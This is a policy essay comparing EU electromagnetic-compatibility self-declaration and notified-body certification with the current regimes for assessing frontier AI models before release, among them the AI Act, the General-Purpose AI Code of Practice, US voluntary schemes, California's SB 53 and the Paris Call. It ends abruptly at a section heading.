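# Self-declaration or outside certification: what EU rules on electromagnetic compatibility suggest for assessing frontier AI before release

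## Who certifies electrical equipment under EU law, and why the question arises for AI

Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) is the ability of equipment to work without disturbing other equipment, and to keep working when other equipment disturbs it. The main European law on EMC is the EU's *Directive 2014/30/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which covers most electrical and electronic goods, from washing machines and LED lamps to computer accessories. Under the directive, a manufacturer may assess its own product, declare in writing that it complies, and start selling it without approval from a public authority. Having an independent body examine the design is optional.

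Governments face a comparable choice between relying on developers' own tests of the most capable AI systems and requiring someone else to assess those systems before public release. The EMC rules are a working example of relying on the maker, and their details show what that reliance depends on.

### The problem the law addresses

A cheap power supply can interfere with a nearby radio. Most small mains adaptors are switching supplies, which chop the incoming current many thousands of times a second to convert it to a low voltage. The chopping produces harmonics, unwanted signals at whole-number multiples of the switching frequency. A supply that switches at 100 kilohertz has harmonics at 200, 300 and 400 kilohertz and so on, and the eleven from 600 to 1,600 kilohertz fall inside the medium-wave broadcast band. A filter inside the adaptor keeps most of this noise in. If the maker leaves the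 filter out to save money, the noise travels along the mains lead, which acts as an aerial, and a radio in the next flat buzzes.

The person who bought the adaptor may not notice the interference it causes, which is one reason for having a law. European Union law makes member states responsible for protecting radio reception, including amateur radio, as well as electricity and telecommunications networks. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Electromagnetic Compatibility Directive 2014/30/EC* (2023) examined 14 kinds of equipment, including switching power supplies.

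The directive's limits matter for any comparison with AI. It excludes products with a radio function, which fall under a separate directive on radio equipment, and products that by their physical nature can neither cause nor suffer a disturbance. It sets separate rules for fixed installations, such as a power plant or a cable network. Most importantly, it is not a safety law. Other legislation covers the danger that an adaptor will electrocute someone. "Risk" in the EMC directive means the risk that equipment will interfere with other equipment or be disrupted by interference.

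### From a general duty to a mark on the box

Directive 2014/30/EU follows the New Legislative Framework, a pattern the EU uses for many kinds of goods. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) dates the framework to 2008, when the EU adopted a decision with model provisions for product laws and a regulation on accreditation, the formal recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent. Legislators copy the model provisions into each law, so lift makers and lamp makers meet much the same vocabulary.

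The pattern starts with essential requirements, the broad legal duties that a product must meet. Annex I of the EMC directive sets two for all equipment, and neither contains a number. The emissions requirement is that equipment must not generate so much disturbance that radio, telecommunications or other equipment cannot operate as intended. The immunity requirement is that equipment must withstand the disturbance its maker should expect in its intended use, without an unacceptable loss of performance. Makers must take the state of the art into account in meeting both.

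*Complying With the EU's EMC Directive Without 3rd Party Testing* (In Compliance Magazine, 2025), a trade article for product engineers, argues that a sensible company would meet these duties even without a law, because complaints and lost sales cost more than good design. That seems right for immunity, since a customer whose device keeps cutting out will return it. The argument seems much weaker for emissions, since the neighbour whose radio buzzes did not buy the device and cannot return it.

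An engineer cannot measure "as intended", so harmonised standards turn the essential requirements into numerical limits and test methods. They set how strong a signal may be at a given frequency, and how a laboratory should arrange the product and its cables to measure it. Three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write these standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat it as meeting the essential requirements that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

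The words "that the standard covers" matter because a standard can leave out ordinary situations. For example, In Compliance Magazine says that no harmonised immunity standard tests for a mobile phone lying right beside another device, which is normal in any home or office. A product could therefore pass every test in the relevant standards and still fall short of the immunity duty. The directive allows for this by requiring a national authority that restricts a product and reports the case to the Commission to indicate whether the fault lies in the product or in the standard.

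Makers do not have to follow the standards. The *Guide for the EMCD (Directive 2014/30/EU)* (2017), a non-binding draft manual for makers and authorities, describes three ways to assess a product: apply harmonised standards, use the maker's own method, or combine the two, for instance with standards for emissions and a separate technical argument for immunity. A company whose machine is too large for any test chamber, or whose technology the standards do not yet cover, may have to use its own method. Its product is then not presumed to comply on any point the standards leave open, and the company must supply clear evidence that the product meets the essential requirements directly.

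Once it has the evidence, the maker signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the product complies with the law. By drawing up the declaration, the maker takes legal responsibility for that compliance. The maker then puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the maker's own statement that the product meets the EU rules that require it, though shoppers sometimes mistake it for official approval.

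### Module A: the maker assesses

The 2008 framework gives legislators a set of assessment procedures, called modules, that get stricter as the risk rises. The EMC directive offers two routes built from these modules. The first option for most makers is Module A, which the law calls internal production control. It amounts to self-declaration, because the maker assesses the product and declares compliance on its sole responsibility.

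The European Union explains in the directive's preamble that the maker is best placed to carry out the assessment because it knows the design and production process in detail. A maker with this knowledge may still lack a good reason to use it honestly. To keep makers honest, the directive relies on a signature, records that an authority can demand, and national penalties, which may include criminal ones for serious infringements.

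Module A begins with an EMC assessment. The maker works out which electromagnetic phenomena are relevant to the product and checks the product against the essential requirements under all normal intended operating conditions. Many products can take several configurations, and the assessment must cover all those that the maker has identified as representative of the intended use. The preamble offers a short cut here. It is enough to assess the configuration most likely to cause the greatest disturbance and the one most susceptible to disturbance, on the reasoning that if the worst cases pass, the rest will too. The choice of worst case is the maker's, and the *Guide for the EMCD* adds that the maker should document it. (One reviewer of the draft guide wanted the passage on worst cases removed, on the ground that the directive did not provide for the method. The preamble does provide for it.)

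Next comes the technical documentation, a file from which another person could judge whether the product complies. It must include an analysis of the risks and, wherever applicable:

- a general description of the product
- design and manufacturing drawings, with the explanations needed to follow them
- a list of the harmonised standards applied, in full or in part, and a description of the solutions adopted where the maker did not apply them
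- results of design calculations and examinations
- test reports

The maker must also control production so that every unit matches the file, and must take account of later changes in the design or the standards. The maker then draws up the declaration and must put the CE marking on each unit before it goes on sale. The maker must keep the file and the declaration for ten years after placing the product on the market.

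Nobody outside the company has to see the file before sale, but a national authority can demand it later if it gives reasons. Authorities also check products already on sale, which is called market surveillance, and can order a maker to correct a product, withdraw it from the supply chain or recall it from users. A maker with reason to believe that its product does not comply must act without waiting for an order.

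Nor does any of these steps oblige the maker to have the product tested in a laboratory. European Union legislators put test reports on the list of documents, but under the heading "wherever applicable". In Compliance Magazine puts the consequence bluntly: a declaration that relies on harmonised standards is in effect a statement that the product would probably pass if someone tested it. The magazine describes four situations in which a maker might reasonably do without a laboratory test of radiated emissions:

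- Calculation or simulation shows that the emissions would be almost certain to fall within the limit.
- The product sits in a shielded and filtered enclosure of proven performance.
- An earlier sample failed, a small modification made it pass, and the factory now applies exactly the same modification to every unit.
- The unchanged product has already passed an equivalent or tougher test, such as a military one.

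This freedom covers only the means of proof. If an authority later measures the product and finds that it disturbs other equipment, a calculation in the file will not make it compliant. Most makers of complicated products will presumably want measurements, and In Compliance Magazine describes using an outside laboratory as common. Even a full set of tests leaves some doubt. According to the magazine, the same product with the same cables can pass in one laboratory and fail in another, and some makers pick laboratories they find more lenient.

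### Modules B and C: a notified body reads the file

The second route is EU-type examination, or Module B, followed by Module C. In Module B, a notified body examines the product's technical design. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products under an EU law and has reported to the Commission. It may not design, make or sell the products it assesses, or offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. Its assessors' pay may not depend on the number or results of their assessments.

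In an examination under European Union EMC law, the notified body reviews the technical documentation "without examination of a specimen". The maker may limit the request to some aspects of the essential requirements and handle the others under Module A. If the design satisfies the requirements in question, the body issues a certificate. If not, it must refuse, give detailed reasons and tell the other notified bodies, which makes it harder for the maker to find a more lenient one. The body also writes an evaluation report, which it may release only with the maker's agreement, although the Commission and the member states can obtain the results on request.

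Under Module C, the maker then ensures that production matches the certified type, signs the declaration and affixes the mark. The notified body does not inspect the factory or take samples from the line, but it must still follow changes in the state of the art that might make the certified design outdated. The maker must also tell the body about any modification that could affect compliance, and the modification then needs the body's additional approval.

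This route is optional for all apparatus, the directive's term for finished products intended for the end-user. Article 14 of the EMC directive leaves the choice between the two routes to the maker, whatever the product and whether or not the maker has applied harmonised standards. Unlike some other EU product laws, it has no list of riskier goods for which a notified body is compulsory. The European Commission evaluation describes the use of a notified body as voluntary and notes that the 2004 directive dropped a mandatory role for such bodies. The *Guide for the EMCD* states that the maker remains responsible for the assessment, even when paying a notified body or test laboratory to do the work.

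### One USB hub, two routes

Suppose a company in Rotterdam wants to sell a USB hub with a mains adaptor under its own brand, and a factory outside the EU designs and builds the hub. The Rotterdam company is legally the manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who has a product designed or made and markets it under their own name. The hub has no Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. If it had, the directive on radio equipment would apply instead.

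Under Module A, the company's engineer first lists the ways the hub could cause interference or be disrupted by it. Fast data signals may radiate from the cables, and the adaptor may push electrical noise back into the mains. A nearby transmitter may corrupt a file transfer, or static from someone's finger may knock the hub offline.

She then looks for standards in the order that the *Guide for the EMCD* prescribes: one for the specific product if it exists, then one for the product family, then a generic standard for the kind of place where people will use the hub. She would probably end up using a family standard for computer and multimedia equipment. The order is practical because generic standards give no specific guidance on how to operate and load the equipment during a test, and for a hub the load is the main thing to settle. She may need more than one standard to cover both emissions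 and immunity.

Each of the hub's seven ports can be occupied or empty, and the hub can draw power from its adaptor or from the computer, which gives 256 configurations before counting different cable lengths or attached devices. The worst-case method makes this number manageable. For emissions, the engineer might test the hub with all seven ports busy, long cables and the adaptor connected. For immunity, the most vulnerable configuration may be different, and the guide warns that each phenomenon can have its own worst case, so the engineer may have to investigate more configurations.

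Suppose she measures the emissions in the company's own workshop and finds them over the limit at one frequency. She clips a ferrite, a ring of magnetic material that absorbs high-frequency noise, around the adaptor lead and measures again, and the hub passes. The ferrite becomes part of the design. The drawings, the choice of worst cases, both sets of measurements and the list of standards go into the file. Noting that the bought-in adaptor already carried a CE marking would not have been enough, because the company is responsible for the whole hub. In Compliance Magazine warns against assuming that two compliant parts make a compliant combination.

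The company makes sure that the factory fits the ferrite to every unit, then signs the declaration, marks the hubs and begins to sell them. It keeps the file in Rotterdam. The law applies to each unit when it goes on the market, so if the company sells the hub for six years, it must keep the records for ten years after the last unit goes on the market. If a new edition of the standard appears in the meantime, the company may usually use either edition for 18 to 36 months. After that, it must assess new units against the later edition to keep the presumption of conformity.

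Now suppose the company prefers a type examination. The engineer does nearly all the same work, because the notified body needs the same file. The company applies to one body of its choice, declares that it has not lodged the same application with another, and states which aspects it wants examined. It might ask about immunity alone if that is where it feels unsure. An assessor reads the drawings, analysis and test reports and considers whether the design is adequate. Module B does not have him test a hub, so if the measurements in the file are wrong, he may spot an inconsistency, but he has no measurements of his own to compare them with.

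Once it has the certificate, the company supervises the factory, signs the declaration and marks the hub as before. The declaration names the notified body and its certificate. The marking looks the same as under Module A because the directive provides for no extra number or symbol, so a customer cannot tell from it which route the company took.

The two routes differ most clearly a year later, when the factory proposes a cheaper adaptor. Under Module A, the engineer decides whether the change calls for new measurements and records her decision. Under the certificate, the company must tell the notified body about any change that may affect compliance and get its approval. The certificate route adds an independent reader at the start and at each such change, but no second set of measurements and no outside check on the factory.

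### What changed in May 2026

The current consolidated text, which merges the directive with its amendments, dates from 30 May 2026. Eduverse's *Essential requirements, presumption of conformity, conformity assessment*, an online copy of parts of that text, has the same wording as before for the two essential requirements, the presumption of conformity, the choice of routes and Module A. Under normal circumstances, the two routes are unchanged for ordinary products.

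The new provisions come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2749 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which amended ten product laws so that goods needed in a crisis can reach the market quickly. It added two definitions and a short chapter to the EMC directive. The chapter takes effect only if the EU has activated its "internal market emergency mode", designated the product as relevant to the crisis, and formally switched on the emergency procedures for it. The Commission may then name other standards, or write common specifications itself, and give products that follow them a presumption of conformity. It may do so where no harmonised standard is available or expected within a reasonable time, or where the crisis severely limits makers' ability to use the existing ones. Makers can no longer rely on this presumption for new products once the emergency ends. National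 authorities must give priority to checking the goods concerned.

For machinery and noisy outdoor equipment, the same amending directive lets a member state authorise a product in a crisis even though the maker has not completed a compulsory procedure with a notified body. The EMC directive has no such exemption, probably because EMC law has no compulsory notified-body procedure to suspend.

Further changes may follow. The European Parliament's *Amending certain Directives as regards digitalisation and common specifications* summarises a proposal to have makers draw up declarations of conformity in electronic form. The European Commission (2026) has also begun to revise the 2008 framework, including its assessment modules, and expected to adopt a proposal in the third quarter of 2026.

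### The same choice for AI

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current capability, together with the software through which people use it. The model is the trained program, and "general-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write code or explain a chemical reaction. The definition includes the software, which determines what tools the model can use and which requests reach it.

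An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. One evaluation might measure how many computer-security problems a model solves, and another how often it complies with requests that its developer has told it to refuse. An outside assessor is any organisation other than the developer that evaluates a model or audits the developer. Unlike a notified body, it needs no legal status.

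Release is when a developer first makes a system available to people outside the company, through a website, a connection that other companies build into their own products, or model files published for download. It corresponds roughly to what EU product law calls "placing on the market", but the law applies this term to each individual unit of a product as it goes on sale, while a developer releases one model that millions of people may use at the same time.

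The EMC directive does not regulate the behaviour of AI models, so anything it suggests about them is an analogy. The analogy is attractive because EU legislators gave the maker's greater knowledge as their reason for self-declaration, and AI developers have that advantage too. A developer knows how it trained its model and can run tests on it that few outsiders could.

The difficulty is that this knowledge is about a physical quantity, the electromagnetic noise from a hub. An engineer can measure it before the first sale, compare it with a published limit, narrow 256 arrangements down to a few bad ones, and expect the next unit from the factory to give nearly the same reading. Harmonised standards depend on all this, and so does a notified body's review of a design from its file. Other parts of the EU rules seem to depend less on measurement. A company can sign a declaration for its product,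 keep records for ten years and correct a fault that comes to light, whether or not anyone could have measured the fault beforehand.

The stakes also differ. EU legislators chose a light procedure for a law about interference and left danger to life and property to other laws, some of which require a notified body. Self-declaration may therefore suit EMC because the risk is measurable, because mistakes usually do little harm, or both. The reason affects how much of the regime could carry over to AI, so we need to establish which parts of it depend on the risk being measurable before sale.

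## What developers must show before releasing a frontier AI system today

As of December 2026, a developer can release a new frontier AI system in the European Union or the United States without outside approval. Before release, EU law requires the developer to evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds, and California law requires it to publish a report. Six American companies have also promised the White House that they will hire auditors.

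The EU has also written rules for AI that closely resemble its rules for electrical goods, with a declaration of conformity, a CE marking and sometimes an assessment by a notified body. These rules do not apply yet, and when they do, they will not cover most of what a frontier developer releases.

### Two tracks in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A system is something people use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. If a system is high-risk, its developer (the "provider" in the Act) must follow a procedure modelled on product law. For the largest general-purpose models, the Act instead sets duties to evaluate, mitigate and report. It does not require CE marking or a notified body for these models.

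One model can be on both tracks. Suppose a company trains a very large model and sells it as a chatbot. The model must meet the duties for large models, but the chatbot is not high-risk, however capable it is, because that label depends on the intended use. If the company also sells a version for screening job applications, that version is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a sensitive use. A much weaker program for the same purpose would be high-risk too.

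If a bank turns the chatbot into a tool for scoring borrowers, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it knows little about how the model works. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, addresses this gap by requiring the chatbot's developer to give the bank documentation, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A clause in the terms of use would presumably be enough.

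### The product track

Article 43 of the Act settles who assesses a high-risk system. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education, employment and critical infrastructure, the developer does so itself, under a procedure called internal control (Annex VI). It has three checks to make:

- that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements
- that the technical documentation shows a compliant system, on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity
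- that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation

The developer then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and, for most uses, enters the system in an EU database. This procedure is close to Module A in EMC law but adds a quality system.

Under the alternative, Annex VII, a notified body does much more than it would in a type examination under the EMC directive. It assesses the developer's quality management system and keeps auditing it afterwards. It can inspect the training and test data. It must run its own tests if the developer's do not satisfy it, and as a last resort it can ask for access to the trained model. The assessor who read the Rotterdam company's file on its USB hub could do none of this. The CE marking also carries the notified body's number, so a buyer can see that an outside body was involved.

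Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric systems such as face recognition can require assessment by a notified body, depending on whether the developer has applied harmonised standards. AI in lifts, medical devices and certain other regulated products follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law, with the AI requirements added.

The EMC directive is not one of those product laws. In 2026, European Union legislators also added a rule that a third-party assessment does not make the AI inside a product high-risk if the product needs that assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety. They gave electromagnetic interference as an example of such a risk. They evidently consider interference by itself minor, which supports the idea that EMC law can rely on makers partly because the stakes are low.

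No part of the high-risk procedure applies yet. Most of it was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, largely because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the omnibus was published in the Official Journal as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. A system already on the market when the new dates arrive generally stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. The 2008 product framework, which the Commission is revising, may also change before those dates.

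### A ban that applies now

Since 2 December 2026, the omnibus has also forbidden anyone to place on the market an AI system that generates realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

The ban covers purpose-built "nudification" apps. It also covers a general-purpose system if its design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the developer has not built in "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Examples in the preamble include data cleaning, training the model to refuse, and output filters.

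The developer judges these safeguards itself, and no outside body checks them before release. Authorities can step in later, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Legally, this is quite similar to the essential requirements for the USB hub, except that the hub's engineer could find a numerical limit in a harmonised standard, while an AI developer so far has only the state of the art as a guide.

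### Duties for the largest models

Most of what EU law requires of a frontier developer comes from Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.

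The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and tampering. It must also prepare technical documentation, which is required for all general-purpose models except open-source ones below the threshold for systemic risk.

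Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or which results are bad enough to hold back a model. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies some of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral were among the first signatories, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

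The Code is weaker than a harmonised standard. Developers may rely on it to show that they comply, but the omnibus notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can therefore question a signatory's compliance without first rebutting a legal presumption.

Under the Code, a developer first writes a framework for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The framework defines tiers of risk and states which ones the developer would accept. The developer then evaluates the model, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If so, it can release the model. It must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or up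 to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report on time. The Office does not have to read or approve the report before release.

The difference from EMC seems to me to lie less in who runs the tests than in who sets the limit.

In both cases the company may do all the measuring. But the hub's engineer compares her reading with a figure published by a standards committee, while the AI developer compares its results with tiers it defined itself.

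### When the Code requires outside evaluators

Signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions.

A developer does not need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that has gone through a full assessment. This exemption could cover many releases, because developers bring out new versions every few months and many closely resemble the last one. It should not cover a model that is clearly more capable in a dangerous field, where an outside opinion would be most useful.

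The other exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, but finds none. The developer may then proceed, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The findings of outside evaluators under the Code go into the report for the AI Office. The evaluators do not issue a certificate, and the developer can release the system without their consent. They are perhaps closer to the test laboratory that an EMC engineer may hire than to a notified body, which must refuse a certificate if the design doesn't meet the requirements.

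### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models through the AI Office. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

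These powers resemble market surveillance. The Office can take a model off the market, but the developer does not have to wait for the Office before releasing it.

Amended Article 75 creates a small exception. It makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment under Article 43, the Office is responsible for that assessment before the system goes on the market.

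Very few systems will qualify. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can need a third-party assessment. AI in regulated products sometimes needs one too, but legislators left those products to national authorities when they put the Office in charge of systems that companies build on their own models. The systems that qualify are therefore, roughly, face-recognition or emotion-recognition services that a frontier developer builds and sells itself but cannot or does not assess alone. A general chatbot or coding agent would not qualify, even if it were very good at breaking into computers. Because the high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the earliest, the Office will probably have nothing to assess until then.

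The Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies rather than to the Office. These bodies act on the Commission's behalf and receive their fees directly from the developer. This differs from EMC law, under which the maker of a USB hub picks its own notified body, and the difference may matter. An AI developer applies to the Commission, which assigns the work and can take it away from a body that does it badly.

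The amended Act gives the Office stronger powers over systems already in use. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to the system. They can also make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that does not cooperate. Until the high-risk rules start, the Office will mainly use these powers to enforce the Act's bans and its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

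### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

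The accord had no dates at first, but in early December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance.

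Oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor would check. The standards are internal, so each auditor may end up checking a company against rules it wrote itself. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the published deadlines requires an audit before release.

It is also unclear who counts as a suitable auditor. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules for the profession, partly so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Both writers work in the industry, and Desai's company sells AI assessments, so they might gain from rules that keep out cheaper rivals, but their concern seems reasonable. EMC law sets conditions for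 the independence of notified bodies, but the accord's published deadlines include none for auditors.

### Early access for the US government

A separate federal scheme, set up by an executive order of June 2026, comes closer to a check before release. Developers can voluntarily give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. A draft had proposed a 90-day window, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, but Trump delayed signing after industry objected, and the final order allows 30 days.

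*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes the framework that followed in August. Companies may submit models for government testing up to 30 days before public release, and in return the government accepts requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. The threshold that determines which models the framework covers is classified. If that is right, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework covered a model that its developer did not submit.

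The government would at least use its own testers, and it may know things about cyberattacks that no company does. But a developer that dislikes the findings is free to release the system anyway, and 30 days is not long to test a general-purpose system, especially if the testers ask for a fix and want to retest.

### State laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law is binding, but it relies mostly on public disclosure. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

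A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are, broadly, risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and their results. The report must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, but the developer does not have to use any.

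After release, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. It also forbids false or misleading statements about those risks and requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published. The framework has some of the force of a declaration of conformity, because a developer that doesn't follow it may be breaking the law.

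The state's attorney general can go to court to seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and the largest developers take in many times more. The law has no procedure for state approval of a model before release.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours.

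### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris on AI safety and security, the widest and vaguest of the recent agreements. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, and notes that the list is still open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China.

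In the declaration's general passages, the signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, and to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". They also plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and findings published in a uniform format. If they follow through, the framework might eventually give developers something like the harmonised standards that EMC engineers use.

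The developers' own commitments are much more cautious. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already invites outside testers would have to change little, and one that does not could argue that testing was inappropriate. The developers promise more firmly to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

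### The regimes side by side

The table includes the EMC directive for comparison. "Power to stop a release" covers both refusal beforehand and withdrawal afterwards.

| Regime | Who assesses | Against what | When | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMC directive | The maker, or a notified body if the maker chooses | Essential requirements, usually through harmonised standards | Before sale | Authorities can order withdrawal or recall; a notified body can refuse a certificate if the maker has asked for one |
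| AI Act: high-risk systems | The developer for most uses; a notified body for some biometric systems and regulated products | The Act's requirements, through harmonised standards where available | Before sale, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | A notified body can refuse a certificate; authorities can order withdrawal or recall |
| AI Act: models with systemic risk | The developer, plus outside evaluators under the Code unless an exception applies | Articles 53 and 55; under the Code, risk tiers that the developer defines | Before release and afterwards | No approval needed; the AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall |
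| AI Act: ban on AI-generated sexual abuse material | The developer | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards | Before release, since 2 December 2026 | Release without the safeguards is illegal; authorities can order withdrawal |
| White House Accord | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | The company's internal standards | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, standards by 31 January 2027; no date for finishing an audit | None |
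| US early-access scheme | Federal agencies, if the developer volunteers | Mainly cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release | None |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Its own published framework | Report due by release | No approval power; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Paris Call | The developer, with independent evaluators "where appropriate" | A common framework that the signatories have yet to write | No date | None |

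## The case for self-declaration, and how often declared products comply

Nearly all the rules now in force for frontier AI let the developer do the assessment before release, much as EMC law lets the maker do it. Self-declaration makes sense because the maker knows the product best, one company is responsible for the result, nobody has to wait for approval, and costs stay low. But the case for it assumes that a signed declaration is usually true, or that someone finds out when it is false. European authorities have been testing that assumption on electrical goods since 2004, and the results weaken the case.

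### Knowledge, responsibility and time

The engineer who designed the USB hub knows why the adaptor lead has a ferrite and which arrangement of ports gave the worst reading, but an outside assessor knows only what she put in the file. To learn the rest, he would have to repeat her work, and the company would pay for it twice. AI developers probably have an even larger advantage over outside assessors, since they have watched earlier versions of a model fail and can test the new one with its safeguards switched off.

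EMC law holds the maker responsible with or without outside certification, but responsibility is clearer when only the maker signs. When a certifier is also involved, each party can rely on the other. The maker may stop looking for faults once it has a certificate, and the certifier may take the maker's measurements on trust.

Under Module A, an engineer can also approve a cheaper adaptor in the same week the factory proposes it. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a three-month review could take up much of the time that a model is the company's best. Delay can even make users less safe, since a new version often fixes faults in the old one.

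### What an outside body would cost

Using a notified body typically adds €5,000 to €20,000 to the cost of bringing a product to market, according to people interviewed for the European Commission's evaluation of the EMC directive. The company still has to pay for any tests, because the body only reviews the technical documentation. Outside laboratories charge €800 to €1,500 a day, and interviewees put the average cost of testing a product at about €15,000. A certificate would therefore raise the total paid to outside firms for an average product to between €20,000 and €35,000.

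That cost matters more when sales are low. The certificate adds 5 to 20 cents to the cost of each hub if the company sells 100,000, but €5 to €20 if it sells 1,000, which could be more than the profit. Small companies also have fewer ways to save on testing, since their own laboratory would cost at least €1 million. In the Commission's survey, 40% of medium-sized manufacturers called conformity assessment "very costly", against 27% of large ones.

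These figures are uncertain because they come from interviews and from survey questions that few companies answered, and because manufacturers have a reason to overstate the cost of compliance. Interviewees and experts also estimated that companies would bear at least 80% of their EMC costs even without the directive, because they want their products to work.

Several companies gave a different reason for avoiding notified bodies, which was that they already pay an outside laboratory and see no point in paying a second one. "Self-declaration" is thus a slightly misleading name for what many of them do, since the company signs the declaration but someone else has often done the measuring. EMC consultants saw some use for notified bodies among newcomers with little experience.

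The argument from money seems weak for frontier AI. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford outside assessors, and it spreads their fees over millions of users. The arguments from knowledge and time apply much better.

### The same case, made for AI

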